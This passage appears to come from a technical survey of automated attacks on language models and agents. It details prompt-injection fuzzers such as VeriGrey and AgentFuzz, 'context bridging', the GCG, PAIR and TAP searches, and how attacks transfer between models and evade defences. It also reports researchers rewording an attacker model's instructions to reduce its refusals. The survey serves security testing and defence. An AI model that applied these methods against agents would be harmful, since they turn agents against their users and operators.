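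Before retraining, the detector correctly classified about 96% of new, unmutated prompts. Over five rounds, its accuracy fell to as low as 65% with changed wording, 71% with changed surface and 70% with changed format. Chen and colleagues conclude that changing the wording evades detection best. But the test prompts were half attacks and half harmless, so false alarms lower the accuracy as much as missed attacks do.

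Their results on a separate set of prompts suggest that false alarms were the main problem. The table shows the detector's accuracy on these prompts before and after retraining on five rounds of data with all three mutations.

| Prompts | Unmutated, before | Unmutated, after | Mutated, before | Mutated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 70.4% | 87.2% | 27.6% | 87.4% |
| Disguised text | 92.8% | 97.9% | 94.8% | 93.8% |
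| Disguised goal | 95.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| Role play | 97.6% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 93.3% |
| Other attacks | 94.5% | 94.5% | 92.1% | 87.4% |

The original detector recognised mutated attacks about as well as unmutated ones, but wrongly flagged 72% of the mutated harmless prompts. Retraining removed most of those false alarms, but the retrained detector missed a few more mutated attacks.

Seeding each round only with missed attacks seems to have caused more real evasion. The detector's accuracy fell to 59% after one round without mutation, and to 37% when the prompts were also reworded, though some of these may have lost their harmful intent because they were reworded after the judge's check. Retraining on these harder examples didn't produce a clearly better detector than rewording alone. After five rounds, overall accuracy on the separate set rose from 82.1% to 93.6% with missed attacks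 and no mutation, and to 93.9% with rewording alone.

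## Generating inputs for tool-using systems

A jailbreak fuzzer sends a prompt and reads the reply. An instruction planted in a calendar entry, telling an agent to email a greeting, can fail at more points. The agent may never open the calendar, the tool's data format may garble the text, the model may ignore it, or the email tool may reject the model's call. In each case, the tester sees only that no greeting was sent.

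Each attempt is also slow. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark in which agents needed 4.9 to 26 seconds per action. At ten seconds per action and three actions per request, a tester can complete 120 runs in an hour, while AFL++ can run more than 10 million inputs on an ordinary program in the same time. But an agent leaves a more useful record than a chatbot, because software can log the name and arguments of every tool call.

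An agent contains a language-model target, which is the model that decides which tool call to make, and a parsed target, which is the code that carries out the call. The code can have the same bugs as any other program. Testers attack the two targets in different ways, although every input for the code has to pass through the model first.

### Dangerous calls in the agent's code

Suppose a hotel assistant has a tool that filters rooms by passing a condition, such as a three-star rating, to Python's `eval`, which runs text as code. A user can attack the operator by putting code in a request. If the model copies that code into the tool's argument, the operator's server runs it. Security researchers call this a taint-style vulnerability, meaning that text from an untrusted source reaches a sensitive operation, called the sink, without an adequate check.

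*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFuzz, which looks for such vulnerabilities by directed fuzzing, which targets chosen places in the code instead of trying to cover all of it. AgentFuzz finds every call to a sink in the agent's code and traces the callers backwards. A language model then reads the names of the classes and methods along each path and writes a request that should make the agent use them. For example, the name `RoomFilter.apply_condition` suggests a request to show only three-star rooms.

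AgentFuzz runs these requests and picks the one with the highest score to mutate next. With the weights that Liu and colleagues used, the score is

$$F = 0.5\,S + \frac{0.5}{x} - (0.2\,n_s + 0.1\,n_c).$$

$S$ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the methods that ran match the path to the sink. The distance $x$ is the number of steps in the code between the sink and the closest point the run reached. The last two terms lower the score based on how often the fuzzer has already chosen this request ($n_s$) and this path ($n_c$), so that the fuzzer doesn't get stuck. A request with a rating of 8, a distance of 2 and one earlier choice of each kind scores 4 + 0.25 − 0.3 = 3.95.

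At a distance of one step or more, the distance term adds at most 0.5, while the rating can add 5, so distance mainly breaks ties. This fits the experiments, in which AgentFuzz found 34 vulnerabilities with the full score, 27 without the rating, and 26 when it chose requests at random.

AgentFuzz has one mutator for each target. The functionality mutator rewords a request so that the model picks the right tool. The argument mutator changes the request so that the tool's argument passes checks in the code. Suppose the filter tool ignores any condition that doesn't contain `filter:`. AgentFuzz runs the tool's code, notes the check that failed, and uses a constraint solver to find an argument that passes, much as Godefroid and colleagues did for ordinary programs. The tester writes only the request, so AgentFuzz finds the longest text that the request and the old argument share, here `stars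 == 3`, and replaces it in the request with the solved value. This relies on the model copying data from the request word for word.

Once a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts harmless code, such as a command to print the number 1, and checks whether the sink receives it.

Liu and colleagues tested AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents, all running on GPT-4o. The agents' code called a sink in 828 places, and AgentFuzz spent up to five minutes on each. It reported 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 agents, and a manual review confirmed all of them. LLMSmith, an earlier tool that analyses code without running it, found ten of these vulnerabilities and raised 332 false alarms.

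The researchers put AgentFuzz's recall at 97%, but that counts only the vulnerabilities they knew about. When they reviewed 83 randomly chosen sink calls that AgentFuzz had passed over, they found one that was vulnerable. At that rate, about ten of all 794 would be vulnerable and the recall would be closer to 80%, though this estimate is weak because it relies on a single case.

In 14 of the 34 cases, harmful code got through only after the researchers added text to overcome the model's refusals or its instructions. Liu and colleagues found that developers tended to rely on a language-model target to guard a parsed one, telling the model to reject risky requests even where a check in the code would have been enough.

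*Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026) uses directed fuzzing to generate requests that make an agent exhaust its resources, and finds 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 agents.

### Vulnerabilities that need several tools

The vulnerability that AgentFuzz missed in the sample stored the user's text and passed it to a sink only during a second exchange. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for a related pattern, in which text passes through several tools. An agent asked for a software patch might search the web, download a file, save it and run it. Each step is reasonable for that request, but together they let a stranger's text run as code.

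ChainFuzzer starts from tools that contain a sink and works backwards to tools that could supply their arguments, directly or through a shared file or database. It then writes a request for each chain of tools, runs the agent and compares the log with the intended chain. If they differ, it repairs the request and tries again. It inserts a test payload only once the agent follows the chain reliably.

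Wu and colleagues confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 20 open-source agents with 998 tools. Of these vulnerabilities, 302 needed more than one tool, so a tester who tries each tool separately would miss them. The total isn't comparable with the 34 vulnerabilities AgentFuzz found, because the two studies tested different agents and several chains can end at the same sink.

A tool can also fail without an attacker. The model calls a tool based on its description, so if the description allows any date format but the code accepts only one, an ordinary request can make the call fail. According to Feng and colleagues, the fuzzer ToolFuzz looks for such bugs in both the documentation and the implementation of tools.

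### Tool calls as coverage

VeriGrey is the fuzzer with the most detailed evidence for the model's side. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes three differences between fuzzing an agent and fuzzing a program. First, branch coverage no longer tracks behaviour, since a coding agent may run the same code around the model when it reads one file as when it overwrites another. Second, the inputs are natural language, and the model can easily ignore inputs that contain random edits or irrelevant instructions. Third, an agent converses, so the tester may need a second agent that talks to it and calls the fuzzer when useful.

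VeriGrey's answer to the first difference is to treat the sequence of tool calls as coverage. It takes an agent, one user task and a list of attacker's goals, and proceeds as follows:

1. Wrap each tool so that it logs its name and arguments whenever the agent calls it.
2. Write one seed for each goal by putting the goal into a fixed template.
3. Run the agent once with each seed planted in a tool result, and store the sequences of calls.
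4. Choose a seed from the pool and set its energy, the number of mutants to make from it.
5. Have a language model write a mutant.
6. Run the agent on the user task with the mutant planted, and log the sequence of calls.
7. If a program confirms that the agent achieved an attacker's goal, save the result as a vulnerability.
8. If the sequence is new, add the mutant to the pool.

The fuzzer repeats steps 5 to 8 for each mutant and then returns to step 4. It does this until the budget runs out. AFL uses the same loop, but with branches instead of tool calls.

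A seed gets one unit of energy if it led the agent to use a tool it had not used before, one if it led to a new transition from one call to the next, and one if the whole sequence was new. Suppose every earlier line in the calendar entry led the agent to read the calendar and answer. A new line makes it read the calendar, search the contacts and answer. No email has gone out, but the line gets all three units, and the fuzzer makes three mutants from it. A seed that produces only a new ordering of familiar transitions gets one unit.

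This feedback has two weaknesses. Most failed lines don't change the sequence of calls, because the agent reads the calendar, answers and stops, so we can't tell from the log which lines came close. The logged label of a call also includes its arguments, so the same email with a different subject counts as a new sequence. Where arguments are free text, nearly every run could count as new, which is the same problem that made top-k patterns useless as a measure of neuron coverage.

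The model writes each mutant from the attacker's goal, the failed text, the calls that followed and a guess at the user's task. Zhang and colleagues instruct it to make the goal look like a necessary step in that task, a technique they call context bridging. In the calendar case, the planted line would present the greeting as part of finding out who is coming. Because it uses earlier failures, this method is similar to the searches with an attacker model, such as TAP, in the next section.

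### What the feedback contributed

Zhang and colleagues ran VeriGrey on all 97 user tasks in AgentDojo. Each task had an average of 8.7 goals and allowed up to 100 agent runs to achieve them. With GPT-4.1 behind the agent, VeriGrey achieved 70.7% of the goals at least once, compared with 37.7% for a black-box baseline. The "33%" improvement in the paper's abstract is this difference in percentage points. The gain was 14 points with Qwen3 235B and 11 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

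The researchers also removed VeriGrey's two main components, one at a time. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, grouped by AgentDojo's difficulty rating for each goal.

| Version | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGrey | 88.1% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 70.7% |
| No tool-call feedback | 79.1% | 20.2% | 21.6% | 59.6% |
| No context bridging | 60.2% | 10.1% | 13.4% | 44.0% |
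| Black-box baseline | 55.2% | 7.6% | 11.3% | 37.7% |

Context bridging mattered more than feedback at every difficulty level. Feedback mattered most for the hard goals, where it doubled the success rate. Hard goals tend to need more steps, and a rule that rewards new sequences of tool calls favours inputs that get the agent further along.

The version without feedback appears to lack the rule for adding seeds, the energy scores, and the log that the mutator reads. The 11 points may therefore come partly from a model reading a log of what went wrong, which isn't coverage in AFL's sense. A version that kept the log but dropped the other two would have shown whether they do.

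The baseline also lacks context bridging, so it doesn't fit its text to the user's task. A developer testing their own agent knows the task because they set it, but a stranger sending a calendar invitation may have to guess it and should expect a smaller advantage over the baseline.

Zhang and colleagues added defences one at a time on a third of the tasks. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result. Delimiters mark the tool result, and the model is told to ignore instructions inside it. A detector stops the agent when a small classifier flags a result. A tool filter has the model list the tools it needs before it starts, and blocks all others.

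| Defence | Goals achieved, VeriGrey | Goals achieved, baseline | User tasks solved, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 41.2% | 85.0% |
| Sandwiching | 65.2% | 17.4% | 86.5% |
| Delimiters | 67.6% | 36.4% | 81.0% |
| Detector | 21.6% | 5.2% | 50.4% |
| Tool filter | 17.4% | 12.8% | 81.7% |

A tester who used only the baseline would conclude that sandwiching stops more than half of the attacks, but it stops hardly any of VeriGrey's. The tool filter worked best and had little downside. If the user asks about the guest list, the filter would probably leave the agent with no email tool to misuse, whatever the planted line says. It can't help when the attacker's goal needs only tools that the user's task also needs.

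With no defence in place, the agent completed the user's task in 42% of the runs that VeriGrey attacked, half the usual rate, so many users would have noticed that something was wrong.

### Coding agents and personal assistants

Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, with ten goals of their own and an average of ten runs per goal. VeriGrey achieved nine and the baseline six. Persuading the agent wasn't always enough. For one goal, it accepted the planted instructions twice but failed both times for technical reasons. It tried a different shell command on each attempt, and a later one succeeded. The goal that VeriGrey didn't achieve required the agent to install a missing program first. The goal's description didn't mention this step, and no planted text led the agent to take it.

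In the tests of OpenClaw, a personal assistant, a verifier agent held the conversations and ran the fuzzer. OpenClaw's users can add skills from a public registry, each consisting of a script and a text that explains it. The seeds were ten skills that security scanners had flagged. Unmodified, only one got OpenClaw to misbehave, whichever model it ran on. With up to 20 runs per skill, VeriGrey found working variants of all ten for Kimi K2.5, nine for Claude Opus 4.6 and eight for GPT-5.2. Testing with known malicious skills alone would have made the assistant look far safer than it was.

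### Tree search and a live browser

*AGENTVIGIL*, an earlier paper by Wang, Siu and colleagues, presents a black-box fuzzer for indirect injections. The fuzzer starts with a collection of good seeds and uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which to mutate, as GPTFuzzer does with jailbreak templates. Unlike VeriGrey, it doesn't monitor the agent's tool calls.

VeriGrey's results don't show which signal works better, because its 33-point gain is over a simpler program rather than AgentVigil itself. AgentVigil's code wasn't available, so Zhang and colleagues wrote a baseline inspired by it that adds every mutant to the pool and mutates each seed once, without a tree search.

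*In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (Cohen, 2025) runs the test in a real browser. The fuzzer opens a generated page in a new tab, has the assistant process it, and counts the attempt as a success if the assistant clicks a link it has no reason to click. After each attempt, a language model receives a description of what happened and writes the next page. A real browser runs the page's scripts and applies its styling, so the fuzzer can test text that a person wouldn't see but an assistant would read. Copying the page's text into a prompt would remove the distinction between visible and hidden text.

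Checking for the click reliably detects one kind of failure. It does not detect when an assistant clicks nothing but includes the attacker's claims in a summary, though Cohen rates summaries among the riskiest features of such browsers.

The paper contributes a test design but no evidence about how often real browser assistants fail. The abstract's main finding is that assistants which blocked every simple attack failed in 58% to 74% of cases by the tenth round of mutation. However, the body of the paper lists these figures as "projected" rates, and the agent in its demonstration is a simplified simulation built for the purpose.

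### Ordinary requests

An agent can also go against its user's intent without any tampering. For example, a smart lock user might ask the agent to give a guest access "tomorrow", and the agent might grant it for the whole day instead of asking which hours. Feng and colleagues built IntenTest (also called TAI3) to find such errors using tests derived from the tools' parameters.

IntenTest uses a language model to divide each parameter's possible values into valid, invalid and underspecified regions. Valid values should lead to a correct call, invalid ones to a refusal or a warning, and underspecified ones to a question. For a month given as a number, 1 to 12 are valid, values such as 0 and 13 are invalid, and expressions like "last month" are underspecified because they depend on context. The model then splits each region into classes of values that the system should handle in the same way.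 IntenTest writes one plain request for each class and then rewords it without changing what the user wants.

To save agent runs, a small language model ranks the reworded requests first. If $I$ is the intended action, written as tokens $I_1, I_2, \dots$, and $u'$ is the reworded request, the ranking uses

$$\sum_i \log P(I_i \mid u', I_1, \dots, I_{i-1}),$$

the log-probability that the small model assigns to the intended action after reading the request. A low value means that the intention is hard to recover, so IntenTest tries that request early. It also keeps a record of rewordings that caused errors, sorted by type of parameter, and adapts them to new tools.

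Feng and colleagues tested the method on 80 tool functions from five domains, including finance and healthcare, with at most five agent runs per class. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the method found an error in 55% to 74% of the classes, depending on the domain and region. A simpler method that reworded requests without ranking or memory scored about 6 points lower on average across the three small models tested. So most of the errors were easy to find once the tester had a list of what to try.

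Existing tests cover little of that list. One safety benchmark has 60 test cases for a `send_email` function, but they fall into only 4 of the 35 classes that IntenTest defines for it. A second benchmark has no invalid values for any of the six functions checked.

In combinatorial testing terms, each parameter is a factor, its classes are the levels, and one request per class gives coverage of strength 1. Testing at this strength could miss an error that appears only when a request combines a vague start time with a list of several guests. A covering array over the same classes would be the natural next step.

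### How much structure a tool schema restores

A tool schema lists a tool's parameters, their types and which are required. Like the hotel grammar for search conditions, a program can use the schema to check whether a call is well formed, and a tester can use it to enumerate calls. Shahriar and colleagues count knowledge of the schema as grey-box access, between black-box and white-box, so an outside attacker may not have it.

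Much of the work in this section depends on that structure. IntenTest derives its classes from parameter types, VeriGrey bases its counts on a fixed set of tools, and ChainFuzzer builds its chains from the links between tools' outputs and inputs. In a sample that Wu and colleagues checked by hand, 96% of the links and 92% of the complete chains were correct, although ChainFuzzer had the tools' source code as well as their schemas.

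However, a grammar produces inputs that the tester can send directly, while a chain of tool calls only describes the behaviour that the tester wants to cause. The tester still has to find a request that causes it. ChainFuzzer's initial requests could reach 27% of the chains, and repairing them using the logs raised this to 95%. This repair is a search that requires an agent run at every step, whereas generating inputs from a grammar requires none.

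Schemas also place few limits on the most important arguments. The body of an email has the same type whether it contains a greeting or a leaked password. In the calendar attack, the recipient is a valid address and the greeting is a valid body, so the call the attacker wanted satisfies the schema as well as one the user asked for.

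## Search guided by gradients or by an attacker model

Most failed injections leave an agent's tool calls unchanged, so they give a fuzzer such as VeriGrey little feedback. Two other kinds of search get a graded signal from nearly every attempt. The first requires a copy of the target model and uses the probability that the model assigns to the reply the attacker wants. In the second, which needs only the target's replies, a judge scores each reply and an attacker model uses the score to write the next attempt.

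### The optimisation problem

With $x_{\text{adv}}$ again standing for the attacker's text and $C$ for the function that embeds it in the fixed input $x_{\text{fixed}}$, Hofer and colleagues define the best attack as

$$x_{\text{adv}}^{*} = \underset{x_{\text{adv}}}{\arg\max}\; P_\theta\big(y^{*} \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}}, x_{\text{adv}})\big),$$

where $y^{*}$ is a target output and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. For a task-universal attack, they add up this probability over a set of tasks and look for one text that makes the sum large.

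A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of $y^{*}$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In practice, a search minimises the negative logarithm of this product, called the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{\text{adv}}) = -\sum_{i} \log P_\theta\big(y^{*}_i \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}}, x_{\text{adv}}),\, y^{*}_1, \dots, y^{*}_{i-1}\big).$$

Suppose $y^{*}$ is a sentence in which the calendar assistant agrees to email the greeting. If a change to the planted line raises the probability of that sentence from one in a million to one in 100,000, the loss falls from 13.8 to 11.5 and the search keeps the change, even though the assistant will almost certainly still just name the guests.

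A model could agree to a request in many different words. Zou, Wang and colleagues therefore target only the opening of the reply in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), because a model that begins by agreeing usually continues. The target opening also restates the request, because otherwise the adversarial text could succeed by changing the subject to a joke. Hofer and colleagues likewise target a sentence that promises the action. This worked better than targeting the tool call itself, which is long and fails if one bracket is wrong. However, a model can promise to send an email and never send it, so a low loss on the target sentence doesn't guarantee a successful attack.

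An attacker who can choose 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has $32{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{90}$ possible texts to search. Even testing every text that differs from the current one by a single token would take about 640,000 runs of the model at each step.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou and colleagues' Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the gradient to decide which changes to test. A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but a token can only be replaced by another token. GCG therefore writes each token as a one-hot vector, a list of 32,000 numbers with a 1 for the current token and 0 for all others. The model multiplies this vector by a matrix to get the token's embedding, the shorter list of numbers that it computes with. This multiplication also works when the vector contains fractions, so the loss has a gradient with one entry per possible token. The more negative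 a token's entry, the more the loss should fall if that token replaced the current one.

With Zou and colleagues' settings, the search starts from 20 placeholder tokens and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient at all 20 positions.
2. Shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative entries at each position, which gives 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 of these swaps at random.
4. Run the model on each of the 512 resulting texts to get its exact loss.
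5. Make the swap with the lowest loss, even if it is higher than before.

Over 500 rounds, this takes 256,000 runs. The search uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps, then chooses among them by exact loss, so the gradient doesn't have to be exact. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore replaces the computed gradient with a prediction.

Choosing among all positions at once made GCG much more effective than AutoPrompt, an earlier method that picks one position before each step and tests swaps only there. With the same number of runs, GCG got the small open model Vicuna-7B to produce 88% of a set of exact target strings, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

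### Why the gradient is only a rough guide

A swap replaces a whole token, which can be a long way from the current one in the space of embeddings. Suppose, for illustration, that an embedding were a single number $v$, that the loss were $(v-1)^2$, and that the current token were at 0. The slope there is −2, which gives these estimates for three other tokens:

| Position of the new token | Estimated change in loss | Actual change |
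|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | −6 | +3 |

The gradient ranks the token at 3 first, although that token is the only one that raises the loss. *TAO-Attack* (2026) attributes much of GCG's inefficiency to this problem, which arises because the ranking mixes the direction of a swap with its size.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, compared the gradient's ranking of shortlisted tokens with the ranking by actual change in loss. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the two agreed at 0.044. A penalty for distant tokens raised this to 0.285. Their version of GCG adds this penalty, favours tokens near the top of the shortlist, and keeps a record of texts it has already tried, which made up about 6% of GCG's tests. On Llama-2-7B, it scored 66.0% with 32,000 runs, about the same as GCG's 65.5% with 256,000. (These figures average the judges' graded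 scores, so they aren't strictly shares of requests.)

With 32,000 runs each, the new version averaged 69.5% across five models and GCG averaged 65.8%. The paper's headline average of 78.1% comes from a variant that also has twice as many free tokens and can place them before the request. Most of the gain over GCG therefore came from the extra tokens and their placement rather than from better use of the gradient.

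*ADAPT* (2026) found a similar weakness in a harmless use of GCG, searching for texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a model. The helpful token swaps came almost evenly from all of the gradient's ranks, so a high rank hardly made a token more likely to help.

### PAIR and TAP

An attacker model can work from the target's replies alone. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) presents PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which the attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. The attacker model then receives the prompt, reply and score and writes another prompt. It keeps the whole history of its attempts, while the target receives each prompt without that history. Chao and colleagues found that many short conversations worked well. PAIR runs 30 conversations of three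 attempts each by default, for at most 90 queries.

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) lets each attempt lead to several others. As Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Tree of Attacks*, each round has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes several variations of each surviving prompt.
2. A judge discards the variations that look unlikely to work, before the target sees them.
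3. The target replies to the rest, and the judge scores the replies. The search stops if one succeeds.
4. The prompts with the highest scores survive to the next round.

In the calendar case, one version of the planted line might score 1 because the assistant ignores it, and another might score 5 because the assistant mentions the email and asks whether to send it. TAP would base its next variations on the version that scored 5.

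The number of variations per prompt is the branching factor $b$, the number of survivors is the width $w$, and the number of rounds is the depth $d$. Starting from $r$ roots, the search tests at most

$$rb + (d-1)\,wb$$

candidates. Hofer and colleagues used $r = 3$, $b = 3$, $w = 8$ and $d = 5$, which gives $9 + 4 \times 24 = 105$. Their GCG runs tested about 205,000 each. They left out the second step because it didn't help with injections, and tested some candidates more than once to get a steadier score.

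PAIR is effectively a tree search that never branches. When Mehrotra and colleagues removed branching from TAP, its success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. When they removed pruning instead, the success rate stayed within 12 points of the full version's, but the search needed nearly twice as many queries.

### TAP and GCG on AgentDojo

Jailbreak tests don't measure how well these methods can make an agent call a particular tool. Hofer and colleagues tested this on 80 task pairs from AgentDojo, combining five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of its four domains. They targeted two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, and GPT-5, a frontier model at the time. They ran each search four times and tested each resulting injection six times. TAP used GPT-5 as its attacker model and GPT-5-mini as its judge.

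| Attack | ASR on Qwen3-4B | ASR on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, fitted to one task | 23.0% | under 1% |
| GCG, task-universal | 24.1% | under 1% |
| TAP, fitted to one task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, task-universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |

The GCG figures for GPT-5 come from injections built on the open models, because GCG needs the target's weights. TAP was not run on Gemma3-4B because no suitable tool-calling software was available for it. The two methods can therefore be compared directly on only one model, which has 4 billion parameters. On that model, TAP was also faster, taking about 0.6 hours per task compared with 1.5 for GCG.

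The low rates on GPT-5 are per attempt, and over four runs the task-universal attack still broke 30% of the pairs.

TAP's advantage varied between domains. On Qwen3-4B, the version of TAP fitted to one task succeeded about 67% of the time in Slack. In Workspace, where all the attacks did worst, task-universal GCG did at least as well as TAP.

The search for task-universal attacks used 18 task pairs from Workspace, Banking and Slack. On Qwen3-4B, TAP's injections worked almost as well in Travel, which the search had never used, as in those three domains. On GPT-5, they worked on new combinations of tasks within the three training domains but never in Travel. Hofer and colleagues interpret the GPT-5 result as overfitting to the training domains. Travel may also be harder to attack, since a bare statement of the goal almost never worked there, even on a small model.

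The successful TAP injections also differed between the two models. Against Qwen3-4B, claims of authority often worked on the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored such claims, and the injections that worked on it read like ordinary document content or a step the user's task required. VeriGrey's context bridging relies on the same idea. GPT-5 often stopped an attack by asking the user a question before acting.

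### The attacker model's skill and its refusals

TAP's results depend heavily on the model that writes the attacks. Hofer and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5-mini in place of GPT-5:

| Attack and target | GPT-5-mini as attacker | GPT-5 as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to one task, Qwen3-4B | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Task-universal, Qwen3-4B | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| Fitted to one task, GPT-5 | 2.8% | 4.5% |
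| Task-universal, GPT-5 | 0.4% | 4.7% |

With the weaker attacker, task-universal TAP did less than half as well as task-universal GCG, which reached 24.1% on Qwen3-4B. So TAP's lead in that setting comes from a strong attacker model as well as from the search. Writing one text that works for many tasks seems to be much harder than writing one for a known task.

Attacker models can also refuse the task, because developers train them not to write attacks. At first, about 47% of the searches with GPT-5-mini ended in an empty injection or a written refusal. In some cases, the attacker model wrote an injection that warned the target not to trust it. Hofer and colleagues reduced the share of empty injections and refusals to about 23% by changing the attacker's instructions and the judge's scoring.

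GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-5-mini, so the table reflects refusal rates as well as attack skill. A low attack success rate from a well-trained attacker model could mean either that the target is robust or that the attacker refused.

### Transfer between models

An attacker without the target's weights can build an injection on an open model and hope that it also works on the target. This looked promising in 2023, when Zou and colleagues built several suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco. At least one suffix worked on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9% of those to GPT-4, but on only 2.1% of those to Claude 2. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, which may explain why the GPT models were so vulnerable.

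For agents, Hofer and colleagues took GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tested them on seven other models, using 20 task pairs.

| Model | Fitted to one task | Task-universal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

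The injections kept much of their effect on Qwen models up to 60 times larger and lost nearly all of it on most models from other developers. Shared architecture or training data therefore seems to matter more than size. The researchers picked injections that had worked on the source model, so a random selection would have done worse on every model.

The experiment used only one source model, whereas Zou and colleagues improved transfer to some models by optimizing one suffix against several. It also tested only GCG's strings of odd tokens, and readable text may transfer better. In Chao and colleagues' tests, prompts that PAIR had written for Vicuna worked 27% of the time on a later version of GPT-4, compared with 4% for GCG's suffixes, although GCG did slightly better on GPT-3.5.

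### Would a better optimiser close the gap?

Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's poor results to unstable optimisation at reasonable computing budgets. They support this with a version of GCG that proposes swaps at random instead of using the gradient. In tests on Slack and Workspace with Qwen3-4B, the random version had an ASR of about 33%, compared with about 25% for ordinary GCG. Both versions used the exact loss to choose among the proposed swaps, so the experiment tests only whether the gradient helps to propose them. A search guided by the loss can still work, and it needs only the probabilities of the target output.

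They also argue for a different explanation, that an injection's meaning matters more than its exact tokens. If GCG merely gets stuck, a better optimiser should catch up with TAP, but if thirty odd tokens can't do what a plausible paragraph does, any optimiser's gains will be limited. TAP apparently had no such length limit, and Li and colleagues' results with more free tokens suggest that the extra length helped.

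*Claudini* (2026) is the best evidence that better optimisers are possible. The researchers gave coding agents 33 published attack algorithms with their results, and had the agents write new ones and test them with a fixed amount of computation. Each algorithm had to make a small open model output ten random tokens. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so the result depends only on the optimiser. For comparison, the researchers used an automatic tuner to adjust the settings of each of the 25 best existing methods over 100 trials. The best algorithm from the agent running Claude Opus 4.6 reached about a tenth of the loss of the best tuned method.

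The researchers then used the new algorithms, unchanged, against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best ones succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best tuned method. Most of the progress came from combining existing methods and adjusting their settings. Opus 4.6's best loss on the training targets was 0.12 when it started with the full collection and 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access.

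The best of these algorithms relies on gradients, but it optimises blends of tokens and gradually turns them into real ones. Hofer and colleagues' result with random swaps may therefore show a weakness in how GCG uses the gradient rather than in gradient-guided search generally.

However, the attack on Meta-SecAlign only had to make the model print one fixed word. An attack on an agent has to make it choose the right tool and fill in the arguments, sometimes over several steps. *Claudini* makes it likely that white-box attacks on open agents can improve a good deal, but it doesn't show that they would beat TAP.

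For closed models such as GPT-5, a better optimiser helps only if its results transfer. The evidence on whether better optimisation improves transfer is mixed. Li and colleagues report that their improved version of GCG also transfers better to closed models. Zou and colleagues found that transfer improved during the first half of a run, then declined as the suffix overfitted its source models.

*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) replaces GCG's gradient ranking with guidance from a diffusion model, a generative model that has learned what ordinary text looks like. The paper reports that its attack succeeds more often than those it was compared with and produces text that people can read. Such text could evade filters that often catch GCG's output by checking how improbable the text is.

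### Attackers that keep what they learn

PAIR and TAP start from scratch on each new case, discarding what earlier searches revealed about a target. Some newer systems keep this information. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent repeatedly edits a program that generates jailbreaks. After each edit, a fixed test runs the program against several models and reports how well each technique worked, along with the judges' reasons for their scores. The agent keeps the edit if the score improves and reverts it otherwise, much like RedDarwin's revisions of published attacks.

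*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to prompt injection. Its system, PIMiner, stores attack strategies in text files that list the targets and tasks each strategy suits, examples, and the conditions under which it fails. For each new case, one model picks the relevant files. An attacker model then makes about ten attempts, using the files, a summary of earlier cases and the record of its own failures. Afterwards, another model updates the files with what worked and what didn't. Training the attacker model's weights, which the next section covers, also carries lessons between cases, but can take tens of thousands of queries to the target.

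On 30 AgentDojo cases, PIMiner succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 86.7%, GPT-5.1 in 53.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 40.0%. It had about ten attempts per case, so the GPT-5.1 figure is more comparable to the 30% that TAP reached over four runs on GPT-5 than to TAP's 4.7% per attempt. With only 30 cases, the 16 successes against GPT-5.1 are also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

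PIMiner carries strategies from one model to another, while Hofer and colleagues' transfer test reused exact strings. Strategies probably transfer better than exact strings because the attacker model rewrites the text for each target and gets feedback on whether it worked. But PIMiner had practised on GPT-5 before it attacked GPT-5.1, so that result is weak evidence of how well its strategies would work on an unfamiliar family of models.

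## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning stores what the attacker learns in the model's weights, whereas PIMiner keeps it in text files. After each batch of attempts, training makes the model more likely to write texts like those that succeeded and less likely to write texts like those that failed. An attacker trained this way can often write a working line for a new calendar entry in a few tries, while TAP tests about a hundred candidates.

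### Policy, reward and sparse reward

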